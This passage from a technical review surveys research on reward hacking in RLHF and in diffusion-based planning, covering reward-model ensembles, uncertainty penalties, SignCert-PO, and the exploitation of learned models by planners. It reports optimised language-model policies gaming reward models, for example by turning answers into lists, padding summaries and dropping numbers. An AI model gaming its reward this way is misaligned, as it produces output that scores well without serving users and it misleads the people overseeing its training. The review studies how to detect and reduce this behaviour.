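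Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much the source of variation matters. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each language model, giving 25 per size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without factual errors.

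The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on test data like the training data. For the largest ones on Reddit summaries, accuracy averaged 71.4 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.8. But given the same 16 candidates, two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked different candidates first more than half the time on Reddit summaries and assistant answers. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more often, and tended to overrate the same selected outputs.

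Ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they shared one. In best-of-n selection on Reddit summaries, judged by a larger reward model, the summaries chosen by the mean score of an ensemble from different runs beat the starting policy's 90 per cent of the time. The figure was 87.3 per cent for an ensemble from a single pretraining run, and averaged 85.3 per cent for single reward models. The rule for combining scores mattered less than the choice of members. Taking the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and taking the minimum generally did worse than the other rules.

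In reinforcement learning, the judge's score sometimes fell as the proxy reward rose. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately, though even those did not prevent it entirely. A second judge, a general language model not trained on the preference data, detected more of these failures. The first judge was trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble and probably shared some of its errors.

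The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Coste and colleagues labelled their data with a gold model and added random mistakes, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences, which reflect raters' systematic habits as well as noise, and trained each policy roughly to convergence. Both studies used models that are small by current standards, so the exact percentages matter less now than the kinds of error that remained.

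### When every member makes the same mistake

Eisenstein and colleagues found five visible changes in the optimised policies' writing that the ensembles did not prevent. In the assistant data, about 8 per cent of responses were lists, and lists were almost equally common among preferred and rejected responses. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer stretches of the original post. News summaries optimised for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid false statements.

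Each habit also appeared with the individual members. The members had learned from the same examples and extended the same weak pattern far beyond the data. For instance, the Reddit summaries that people preferred were on average slightly longer than the ones they rejected, but much shorter than those the policy eventually wrote.

A simple model shows why no combining rule fixes this. Split a member's error on an output into a part $b$ that all members share and a part $e_i$ of its own:

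$$r_i = R + b + e_i.$$

Adding $b$ to every score raises the mean and the minimum by $b$ and leaves the variance unchanged. Suppose an answer written as a list deserves a 2, but all three members overrate lists and give it 5.0, 5.1 and 4.9. The minimum is 4.9 and the variance is close to zero, so every rule in the table would still give the answer a score near 5.

Larger ensembles hardly help. If each member's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two members' errors have correlation $c$, the error of the mean of $k$ members has variance

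$$\sigma^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{k}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.8, averaging five members reduces the error variance by 16 per cent, and averaging infinitely many would reduce it by 20 per cent. The expected variance among the members is only $(1-c)\sigma^2$, a fifth of the actual error variance, so an engineer who used disagreement to measure risk would badly underestimate it. The five networks that McKinney and colleagues averaged in the two-room task did much better because their scores for the outer room were mostly arbitrary, so their false peaks fell in different places.

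Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, states the assumption behind this kind of caution explicitly:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\hat r(s,a) - R(s,a)|\,\big] \le f(\sigma_m, \sigma_h).$$

Here $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement within an ensemble, $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among human annotators, and $f$ increases with both. $f$ is useful only if it is also small when both are small. The lists break this condition because the ensemble members agreed and were wrong.

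Singha reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer cases of reward exploitation in grid worlds and simulated control. The annotators were simulated, however, so the experiments don't show how well human disagreement tracks a reward model's errors. Lowering the score where annotators disagree also penalises well-understood answers on which people have different tastes.

### One formula behind the three rules

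Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive seemingly separate ensemble rules from one expression. They start with a distributional reward model, which gives each output a probability distribution $p(r)$ over possible rewards, and look for a single effective reward $\tilde r$ that can replace the usual score in the KL-penalised objective.

Their first derivation extends the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty, in which $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence in favour of an output. If the reward is uncertain, Bayes' rule says to average the evidence over $p$. The best policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$. Matching this to the usual form $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\tilde r/\beta}$ gives

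$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}} = \beta \ln \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right].$$

The exponential function curves upwards, so possible high rewards count for more than equally likely low ones. The effective reward is therefore at least the mean, with a bonus for uncertainty.

Their second derivation assumes that $p$ itself may be wrong in the most damaging way. An imaginary adversary replaces $p$ with another distribution $Q$ to make the reward look as low as possible, but pays $\beta$ for every nat of divergence from $p$:

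$$\tilde r_{\text{rob}} = \min_Q \left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p)\right\}.$$

The algebra is the same as for the tilted policy. Define $Q^*(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/Z$, where $Z = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$. The expression in braces then equals $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, Q^*) - \beta \ln Z$. The first term is zero at $Q = Q^*$ and positive otherwise, which leaves

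$$\tilde r_{\text{rob}} = -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right].$$

This is never above the mean, so uncertainty now incurs a penalty. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $e^{tr}$ is $e^{\mu t + \sigma^2 t^2/2}$. Setting $t$ to $1/\beta$ and then to $-1/\beta$ gives

$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}} = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}, \qquad \tilde r_{\text{rob}} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

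The bonus comes from trusting $p$ and treating exponentiated reward as evidence, while the penalty comes from distrusting $p$. A designer who trusts $p$ and only wants the highest average reward, less the KL penalty, should use neither, because averaging that objective over the uncertain reward replaces the reward with its mean, $\mu$. If $p$ were correct, its mean would already allow for the luck in picking the top scorer, as the shrinkage factor did for normally distributed noise. The case for the uncertainty penalty is that reward models don't estimate their own uncertainty very well.

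All three ensemble rules follow from the penalty version. As $\beta$ grows, changing $p$ becomes too expensive for the adversary and the result approaches the mean. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the result approaches the minimum. The normal case is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. For the output that scored 5.0, 1.0 and 0.0, the exact formula and the normal approximation give:

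| $\beta$ | Exact effective reward | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 0.78 | −0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −21.33 |

The approximation is good at large $\beta$, but at small $\beta$ it falls far below the lowest score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the members' scores could justify such a value. They still recommend the approximation as the default for small ensembles, because a single low score dominates the exact formula when $\beta$ is small. The variance is also hard to estimate from so few members. With five, its relative standard error is $\sqrt{2/4}$, or about 71 per cent.

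In practice, the formula would often give a $\lambda$ that is far too cautious, although it appears to remove the need for tuning because engineers have already chosen $\beta$ for the KL penalty. A KL coefficient of 0.01 implies $\lambda = 50$, which would lower the example's score from 2 to about −231. Coste and colleagues got good results with a $\lambda$ of 0.5 in best-of-n and used 0.1 in the PPO runs where they tracked disagreement. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes and that they equate them only for simplicity. Their paper is theoretical, so the right amount of caution still has to be found by experiment.

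Some methods get $p$ from a single network instead of an ensemble. They compute a normal distribution over the weights of the network's final layer, which gives a mean and a variance in one pass. Whatever its source, the variance helps only if it is large where the reward model's errors are large.

### Weighting GRPO by uncertainty

GRPO makes uncertain scores more dangerous because it compares each response's score with the others in its group. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A concise, useful answer scores 8, a long answer full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20, and the group's mean is 9. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the useful answer has an advantage of −0.15 and the long one has +1.66, so training would make the useful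 answer less likely.

One method uses a reward model that predicts a set of quantiles, which are values that the true rating should fall below with given probabilities. The median serves as the reward. Conformal prediction then uses held-out ratings to set an interval around the prediction wide enough to contain, say, 90 per cent of true ratings. The interval is wider for responses whose ratings are harder to predict.

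Pan and colleagues convert the width of each interval into a noise variance $\sigma_i^2$. They subtract the group's average noise variance from the observed variance of its scores to estimate the variance of true quality, $\sigma_s^2$. The new advantage is

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_i^2} \cdot \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma_s}.$$

The first fraction is the shrinkage factor from the theory of noisy selection, calculated separately for each response. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the buzzword answer and 1 for the other three. The observed variance is about 44 and the average noise variance is about 26, so $\sigma_s^2$ is about 18. The buzzword answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40. But the useful answer's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22, because the mean still gives the inflated score full weight. Correcting the sign would require a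 weighted mean.

The reported experiments cover only the reward model. On the half of each test set where the model was most certain, its predictions explained 54, 79 and 98 per cent of the variation in ratings in three datasets. The best competing methods reached 53, 77 and 96 per cent. Pan and colleagues claim less reward hacking in the abstract, but leave broader tests of reinforcement learning to future work.

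It is risky to assume that the benefit will carry over, for two reasons. The intervals' 90 per cent guarantee applies to responses from the same distribution as the held-out ratings, and optimisation moves the policy away from that distribution. The width of an interval also reflects the spread of ratings among similar responses rather than a lack of data, so a response unlike anything in the training set could still receive a narrow interval.

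### How easily an update would reverse

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents SignCert-PO, a method that calculates the size of the smallest change to the reward model that would reverse the sign of each response's advantage. That sign determines whether training makes the response more or less likely. The method needs neither an ensemble nor the reward model's training data.

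Most reward models compute a list of numbers $h$ describing the response, then multiply it by a final layer of weights $w$. If the advantage is the response's score minus the group's average, it equals $A_j = w \cdot (h_j - \bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average description. Changing $w$ by a vector of length $\epsilon$ can change this advantage by at most $\epsilon\,\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert$. The smallest change that brings it to zero therefore has length

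$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}.$$

A response has a small $\Delta_j$ if the reward model represents it very differently from the rest of the group but scores it close to the group average. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, which gives the advantage's worst case over all changes of length up to $\epsilon$. For example, if two responses both have an advantage of 0.5 and their representations are at distances of 1 and 10 from the group average, their values of $\Delta_j$ are 0.5 and 0.05. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the first response's advantage falls to 0.4 and the second's to −0.5.

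The method keeps negative multipliers rather than rounding them up to zero, so it pushes against the reward model on fragile responses. It sets $\epsilon$ from a chosen quantile of $\Delta_j$ in each batch. In one set of tests the quantile was 0.4, so training reversed the direction of the update for 40 per cent of responses.

The table shows how often each trained policy's responses beat human-written references, according to a stronger judge. The baseline is a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. The ensemble has three members and uses the variance penalty. The support method is Dai and colleagues' penalty on tokens outside the reward model's data. AdvPO is an earlier method that estimates uncertainty from the reward model's last layer and its training data.

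| Task and policy | Before training | GRPO baseline | Ensemble | Support method | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 40.4% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Reddit, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 78.3% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Reddit, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 50.0% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Reddit, Qwen 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 63.1% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
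| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 31.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 43.8% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO came first in five of the six rows, though its lead was sometimes within the variation between runs. It added almost no training time. The ensemble did worse than the baseline on every Reddit summary task, but its members were smaller than the single reward models, to keep the total size similar. The comparison is reasonable for a fixed compute budget, but it doesn't adequately test what a full-sized ensemble can do. However, larger members did not improve the result for the 1-billion-parameter policy.

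The settings for every method were chosen using the judge's win rate, which a real project would have to replace with human comparisons. SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty, since its gold score collapsed when the penalty's coefficient was only 0.001. The gains were largest when the reward model had little training data.

A reward model's output can also be robust to small changes and still be wrong. A reward model that has firmly learned to prefer long answers could give a bad long answer a large advantage and a large $\Delta_j$, so SignCert-PO would leave most of the update in place. Like an ensemble, SignCert-PO is better at finding accidental errors than well-learned ones.

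### Does conservative training backfire later?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, argue that caution at one stage of training can increase reward hacking at the next. Their form of caution is to keep the policy strongly tied to a reference policy, rather than to lower the score of uncertain outputs. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with DPO on a fixed set of comparisons, using $\beta$ values of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379, where a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its reference. They then trained each policy on school mathematics problems, with the mean score of three smaller reward models as the proxy reward and the share of correct answers as the true reward.

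Sahoo and colleagues used one reward model's internal representation to measure how far the policies' responses lay from the average of the reward models' training data. More conservative training, with a higher $\beta$, brought the responses closer to that average but did not reduce disagreement among the reward models. Between the lowest $\beta$ and the highest, the distance fell from about 0.175 to 0.163, while the standard deviation among the three reward models rose from 1.80 to 2.09.

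This is less contradictory than it looks, because the listed procedure measures distance before the second stage of training, while the disagreement figures appear among the results of that stage. Distance from an average is also a crude measure of coverage. For example, the centre of a ring is close to the average of the ring's points but far from all of them. The comparisons were for general chat, so the reward models may have had little basis for scoring mathematics, whichever policy wrote the answer.

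The claim in the title is based on another quantity, the "Goodhart gap", which is the proxy reward minus the true reward after each is divided by the absolute value of its starting value. The positive gaps summed to 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 for the three values of $\beta$, which Sahoo and colleagues interpret as increasing damage from reward hacking.

However, the gap was negative for most of training, which by this definition means that the true reward had done better than the proxy relative to its start. In the run with the lowest $\beta$, the gap reached about −3,000,000, probably because the first accuracy reading was zero, which would leave only a constant of about $10^{-7}$ in the denominator. An accuracy of 36 per cent later in the run would then produce a gap of about that size. Any correct answers would make the gap hugely negative, and negative values don't count towards the total.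 The least conservative run might therefore appear to have the least hacking only because its first accuracy reading was zero.

Even without this problem, results from three values of $\beta$ would be weak evidence. Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation and call it statistically significant, but three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. They report no error bars or repeated runs. The strength of the KL penalty in the second stage also depended on $\beta$, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the first stage.

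The paper proposes that a high $\beta$ makes the policy's responses less varied, which pushes them outside the reward models' data. This explanation also has little support. Entropy, a measure of variety, was almost the same for all three policies, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the distance measurements suggest the opposite of the proposed effect. The appendix derives that entropy should rise with $\beta$, although the main text says it should fall.

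The title's claim could still be true, but this experiment does not establish it. A better test would use the same second-stage penalty for every policy, repeat each run with several seeds, and report accuracy and proxy reward separately instead of dividing each by its first measured value.

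## Searching for trajectories under a generative model

Planning means predicting where different sequences of actions would lead and carrying out the one with the highest predicted reward. The optimiser chooses a whole trajectory and can adjust every number in it. A plan of 300 steps with ten numbers per step has 3,000 numbers to adjust, so the optimiser has many ways to produce impossible movements that score well.

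The usual protection is to make likelihood part of the objective. Let $p(\tau)$ be a generative model of trajectories, trained on recorded behaviour. The planner looks for

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_\tau\ \left[\hat r(\tau) + \lambda \ln p(\tau)\right],$$

where $\lambda$ is the price, in units of reward, of each nat of log-probability. It plays the same part as $\beta$ in the KL penalty, and $\tau^*$ is the single most probable trajectory under the tilted distribution with $\beta = \lambda$.

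Suppose a plan consists of one number $x$, a robot's walking speed in standard deviations above the average recorded speed. Recorded speeds are normally distributed, so $\ln p(x)$ is $-x^2/2$ plus a constant. The reward model has learned that faster is better, $\hat r(x) = 2x$. The true reward is $2x - x^2/2$, because a robot that walks too fast falls over. The planner maximises $2x - \lambda x^2/2$, which gives $x = 2/\lambda$:

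| $\lambda$ | Chosen speed | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 16 | −16 |

Here the plan changes smoothly as $\lambda$ falls, but a reward model can also have isolated false peaks. Suppose its score at exactly $x = 8$ were 30 instead of 16. The planner's objective would then be $30 - 32\lambda$ for that plan and $2/\lambda$ for the best ordinary plan. The planner chooses the false peak only when $\lambda$ drops below about 0.865. The chosen speed then jumps from 2.3 to 8, and the true reward falls from 1.95 to −16. An engineer would see no sign of this drop in the results at slightly higher values of $\lambda$.

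### A denoiser that points towards likelier behaviour

A planner that follows gradients needs the gradient of $\ln p$, the direction in which a small change makes the trajectory more likely. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, obtain it without computing $p$ at all. They add random noise to recorded trajectories and train a network, the denoising autoencoder, to recover the originals. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the best possible denoiser is

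$$g(x) = x + \sigma^2\, \nabla \ln p_\sigma(x),$$

where $p_\sigma$ is the distribution of the noisy data. Subtracting the input from the output and dividing by $\sigma^2$ therefore gives the gradient.

In the walking example with $\sigma = 0.5$, noisy speeds have a variance of 1.25. The best guess for the true speed behind a noisy reading of 2 is $2/1.25 = 1.6$, by the same shrinkage that applies to a noisy reward. The guess is below 2 because slower speeds are more common, so noise has more often raised a reading of 2 than lowered it. The correction is $1.6 - 2 = -0.4$, and dividing it by $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ gives $-1.6$, the gradient of $\ln p_\sigma$ at that point.

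In these experiments the reward formula was known, and the errors were in the dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The planner runs this network forward through a sequence of actions, adds up the rewards of the predicted states, and adjusts the actions to raise the total. Wrongly predicting a rewarding state raises the total just as a false reward would. The likelihood term depends only on how closely a trajectory resembles the recorded behaviour, so it can guard against both kinds of error, as long as the reward model's labels cover that behaviour. A few hundred labelled clips may not cover thousands of hours of recordings.

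Boney and colleagues apply the penalty to short windows of the plan rather than to the whole trajectory. In practice, they subtract a multiple of $\lVert g(x) - x \rVert^2$ from the predicted reward, which is simpler than following the gradient of $\ln p$ but not equivalent to it. This penalty is zero wherever $p_\sigma$ is flat, including midway between two equal clusters of data, where the behaviour may be rare.

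Their first task was a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. The goal was to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour while keeping the pressure below a safety limit. They trained a dynamics model on about 500,000 steps of operation and planned 300 steps, or 30 hours, ahead. Without the penalty, the plan moved the valves abruptly, the simulator's results differed greatly from the predictions, and the pressure exceeded the limit. With the penalty, the plant reached its targets in about ten hours, much faster than with the controllers engineers had designed.

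The other tasks were in simulated control. The experiments on HalfCheetah, the running task, used dynamics models refined over 300 episodes of earlier training. They compared gradient-based search for actions with the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences and resamples around the best ones.

| Search method | Return without penalty | Return with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | 10,955 | 12,967 |
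| Gradient search | Failed | 12,796 |

Unpenalised gradient search chose actions that drove the simulator into unstable states. The gain for the cross-entropy method is less certain, because the returns varied by about 3,000 across three models and five episodes. Each dynamics model was an ensemble, so averaging several networks was not enough to stop the gradient search from finding their errors. On the simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart, the penalty made no noticeable difference, because the planner stayed within the data even without it.

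When Boney and colleagues trained from scratch, the simulated body learned to run within a few episodes but stopped improving after about ten. It never performed as well as the older method did after 300 episodes. They attribute this at least partly to the penalty, which discourages the unfamiliar movements that would have supplied new data.

### Planning with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a denoiser trained at many noise levels. For each level $i$, training mixes a recorded trajectory $\tau^0$ with normal random noise $\epsilon$:

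$$\tau^i = \sqrt{a_i}\,\tau^0 + \sqrt{1 - a_i}\,\epsilon.$$

The number $a_i$ falls from nearly 1 at the first level to nearly 0 at the last, where almost nothing of the original remains. The network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $\tau^i$. To generate a new trajectory, the software starts from pure noise and works back through the levels, removing some of the predicted noise at each one and adding a little fresh noise. The prediction also gives the gradient of the log-probability, which is approximately $-\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i)/\sqrt{1 - a_i}$, where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's output.

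*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduces Diffuser, a planner built on this idea. Diffuser represents a plan as a grid in which each column holds the state and action for one time step, and it denoises all the columns together. Predicting one step after another lets errors accumulate and makes it harder for early actions to depend on where the plan has to end.

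Diffuser draws plans from a distribution proportional to $p(\tau)\,h(\tau)$, where $h$ favours the plans that the designer wants. If $h(\tau)$ is $e$ raised to the total reward, this is the tilted distribution again, over whole trajectories. Sampling from it exactly is not feasible, so Diffuser approximates it by adding a nudge to each denoising step:

$$\tau^{i-1} = \mu_i + \omega\, \Sigma_i \nabla \hat J(\mu_i) + \text{noise of variance } \Sigma_i.$$

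Here $\mu_i$ is the cleaner plan that the diffusion model proposes, $\hat J$ is a separate network that predicts total reward from a noisy plan, and $\omega$ sets the strength of the guidance. If $\Sigma_i$ is 0.04 and the gradient for one number in the plan is 5, guidance with $\omega = 1$ moves that number by 0.2, which is one standard deviation of the noise. After each denoising step, the planner resets the plan's first state to the robot's actual state. When denoising ends, the robot carries out the first action, and the planner starts again from the new state. To reach a goal without a reward network, the planner can fix the last state as well as the first and let the diffusion model fill in the rest.

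This second method produced Diffuser's most striking results. On mazes with a fixed goal, Diffuser averaged 119.5, where 100 is a reference expert's score, and the best earlier learning method in the comparison averaged 47.0. With a new goal in every episode, Diffuser averaged 129.4 and the earlier method 16.9. Guidance by a learned reward predictor did less well, averaging 77.5 over nine locomotion datasets, against 51.9 for plain imitation and 78.9 for the best earlier method. When Janner and colleagues used the diffusion model only to predict outcomes inside a conventional optimiser, the combination performed no better than random actions.

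### The likeliest trajectory is not a typical one

Maximising the reward-plus-likelihood objective gives one best trajectory, whereas Diffuser draws a sample, and the two can look very different even without a reward. If recorded walkers step right 60 per cent of the time and left 40 per cent, the likeliest single path over 100 steps is 100 steps to the right. Any particular path with 60 steps right and 40 left is about 11 million times less likely, but there are about $10^{28}$ such paths. A typical walker therefore ends up about 20 steps to the right of the start, and almost no walkers end up 100 steps away.

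The likeliest trajectory can also be atypical when movements are continuous. If a trajectory consists of 1,000 independent, normally distributed numbers, the likeliest one has every number at its mean, while a typical recording lies about 32 standard deviations from that point. Raising $\lambda$ pulls a plan towards the likeliest trajectory, which may be unnaturally smooth and unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

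Samples avoid this problem but vary in quality. A planner can draw several and keep the one with the highest predicted reward, but this brings back the risks of best-of-n sampling.

### When guidance pushes a plan off the data

Sampling keeps plans typical only if the guidance is accurate and not too strong. Lee and Choi show that the usual reward predictor gives the wrong guidance even if it has learned its training task perfectly. Sampling correctly from the tilted distribution requires the gradient of

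$$\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{J(\tau^0)} \mid \tau^i\right],$$

where the average is over all the finished plans that the noisy plan $\tau^i$ might become. A network trained to minimise squared error learns the plain average, $\mathbb{E}[J(\tau^0) \mid \tau^i]$.

Suppose a plan will earn either 0 or 4, and let $q$ be the chance of 4. The network learns $4q$, which has a slope of 4 everywhere. The correct quantity is $\ln(1 + q(e^4 - 1))$, whose slope is about 35 at $q = 0.01$ and 1.9 at $q = 0.5$. The usual guidance is therefore too weak when success is unlikely and too strong when it is more likely. Raising $\omega$ to correct the first error makes the second worse.

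Lee and Choi also prove that for some noisy plans the error in the gradient is at least proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values in the plan. A plan with 100 times as many values can have an error ten times as large. The proof shows that such plans exist, but not that they usually occur during planning.

A theorem in the robot-planning paper by Yang and colleagues gives a condition under which the plan moves away from the data, which they call "manifold rupture". Let $D$ be the plan's distance from the manifold, $F$ the part of the guidance that points directly away from it, and $C$ the largest pull that the denoiser can exert. If

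$$D\,(F - C) - \tfrac{1}{2}R > 0,$$

where $R$ bounds a term due to random noise and the curvature of the manifold, then the next small denoising step increases the expected squared distance. With $D = 2$, $F = 10$, $C = 6$ and $R = 4$, the left side is 6, so the plan drifts further out. The denoiser's pull has a ceiling, but a designer can make the guidance as strong as they like.

Their guidance steers a plan around obstacles rather than towards reward, but the theorem applies to any added force. They tested it in a maze with a forbidden circle near a narrow corner, over 100 episodes. Plain Diffuser, which did not account for the circle, reached the goal 52 per cent of the time and hit a wall 26 per cent of the time. SafeDiffuser corrects the plan during denoising, and its corrections produced plans that stayed just outside the circle but that the simulated robot often could not follow.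 The robot hit a wall in 40 per cent of episodes, entered the circle in 23 per cent, and succeeded in only 36 per cent.

A plan can also be unfamiliar as a whole even when every part of it is familiar. Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser only on straight paths, and it produced V-shaped ones by joining two paths where they crossed. They reasonably count this as a strength, because a planner that could only repeat whole recordings would be of little use, but it is also a risk when the reward is learned. Suppose a robot's recordings include carrying a full cup of coffee and turning an empty cup upside down, and its sensors don't register whether a cup is full. Joining these movements spills the coffee, yet each short window of the plan looks normal. A reward model trained on clips lasting a second or two, like those Christiano and colleagues used, might score both halves highly.

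### Detecting and repairing bad plans

Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, use the diffusion model to check a finished plan. They add a lot of noise to the plan, denoise it, and measure how far the result is from the original. The restoration gap is this distance averaged over several draws of noise. A normal plan tends to return to something close to itself, but a plan that passes through a wall has a larger gap because denoising moves it to a route more like those in the data. In the walking example with noise of standard deviation 2, the best guess of the original speed is a fifth of the noisy speed, so denoising brings a plan at speed 6 back to about 1.2 on average.

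In a large maze, plans that crossed walls had clearly higher restoration gaps than plans that did not. Lee and colleagues then trained a second network to predict the gap and subtracted its gradient from the guidance, to steer the planner away from plans with high gaps. On block stacking with a simulated arm, the average score rose from 48.8 to 58.2.

The gap predictor is also a learned network, so strong search can exploit it. When Lee and colleagues gave the planner a larger budget in the large maze, performance fell because the guidance began to produce plans that exploited the predictor's errors. They reduced the problem by also penalising predictions that depend too heavily on a few isolated moments of the plan, which raised the block-stacking average to 61.0. Boney and colleagues had argued that planning would not exploit a denoiser, because a denoiser models the gradient directly.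 That argument is weaker for the version they ran, which treats the size of the denoiser's correction as an ordinary network output and differentiates it.

Lee and Choi avoid a second network by comparing the plan with recorded trajectories at every denoising step. Their method, Local Manifold Approximation and Projection (LoMAP), first estimates a clean version of the noisy plan and finds the recorded trajectories most similar to it. It adds noise to those trajectories to match the plan's current noise level, then finds the few directions that account for 99 per cent of the variation among them. It then removes every part of the plan that lies outside those directions. For example, if the similar trajectories differ only in their first two coordinates and are zero in the third, a plan at (2, 1, 0.8) becomes (2, 1, 0).

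The table gives average scores. The Diffuser row comes from the original paper, and reruns by Lee and colleagues differed by up to 4 points.

| Method | Mazes, fixed goal | Mazes, changing goal | Locomotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 119.5 | 129.4 | 77.5 |
| With gap guidance | 125.3 | 135.5 | 81.2 |
| With gap guidance and extra penalty | 128.5 | 136.4 | 81.6 |
| With LoMAP | 136.3 | 138.9 | 82.8 |

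LoMAP helped most on long mazes where a simulated four-legged body must walk to the goal. A two-level planner, which first chooses intermediate goals and then plans the movements between them, improved from 55.3 to 86.7. Without projection, many of its intermediate goals lay on routes that went through walls. LoMAP also produced more varied plans than gap guidance, which tended to concentrate plans on a few routes.

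Projection limits the direction of a change but not its size. In the three-coordinate example, a plan at (200, 1, 0.8) would become (200, 1, 0), which is still far from any recording. Projection also does not correct the reward predictor, so if the predictor overrates some recorded way of moving, a planner using LoMAP can still choose it.

Yang and colleagues take the safety correction out of the denoising process altogether. They group recorded states into a few dozen clusters and link two clusters if the recordings contain a transition from one to the other. Then they delete the unsafe clusters and find the cheapest route through the rest, where each link costs

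$$\lambda_{\text{dist}} \times \text{distance} \; - \; \lambda_{\text{prob}} \ln P(\text{next cluster} \mid \text{current cluster}).$$

This is the reward-plus-likelihood objective on a graph small enough to solve exactly, with negative distance as the reward. With $\lambda_{\text{prob}} = 1$ and distance ignored, one transition that occurs 1 per cent of the time adds a penalty of 4.6, more than the combined penalty for six transitions that each occur half the time. A diffusion model then fills in the short movements between clusters, with both ends fixed and no safety guidance.

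In the maze with the forbidden circle, this planner succeeded in 98 per cent of episodes with the best of nine settings of one training parameter, and in 85 per cent with the worst. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits walking and navigation better than handling objects, where the right next move from the same arm position can depend on what the hand is holding.

### Diffusion planning on a real robot

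Most of these results come from simulators whose physics matched the training data. *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (Huang, Balim and colleagues, 2025) ran a diffusion planner on a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot. The planner looks 11 steps ahead at 50 steps per second, or about a fifth of a second. At each denoising step, it follows the reward gradient and then clips each joint angle and speed to its permitted range. It also generates several candidate plans and picks the one with the highest predicted reward.

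This let them change the robot's behaviour without retraining. A network that predicts energy use cut battery consumption by 20 per cent on a long walk. A reward for staying level helped the robot withstand blows from a swinging 3.8-kilogram weight, raising its success rate in the hardest condition from 60 to 90 per cent. The robot also lowered its body from 25 to 18 centimetres while walking, a transition absent from the recordings, which included both heights separately.

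In simulation, Huang and colleagues compared gradient guidance with selection. Choosing the best of 100 unguided plans lowered the energy penalty from 0.825 to 0.626, while guiding a single plan lowered it to 0.519 and doing both lowered it to 0.482. Guidance, which can reshape a plan, found more reward than selection did, and for the same reason it would probably find more of a reward model's errors. These experiments didn't test that, since their learned rewards predicted simple physical quantities such as height and energy.

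The generative model mattered more than any of these choices. It was first trained on recordings from a simulator with fixed conditions. With a planner based only on those recordings, the robot crossed a 10-metre course in 20 per cent of attempts at half a metre per second and in none at one metre per second. Huang and colleagues then ran the planner in simulators with varied friction, weight and motor strength, kept the trajectories with the highest returns, and retrained the diffusion model on them, giving more weight to the better ones. With the new planner, the robot succeeded in every attempt at all three speeds tested. Staying close to recorded behaviour had helped little when the recordings did not represent the conditions the robot would face.

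The returns used in that retraining came from the simulator rather than from the planner's own reward predictor. If a learned reward model had supplied them, any behaviour it scored too highly would have become more common in the data, and the next planner would have modelled that behaviour as normal.

### Asking a sequence model for a high return

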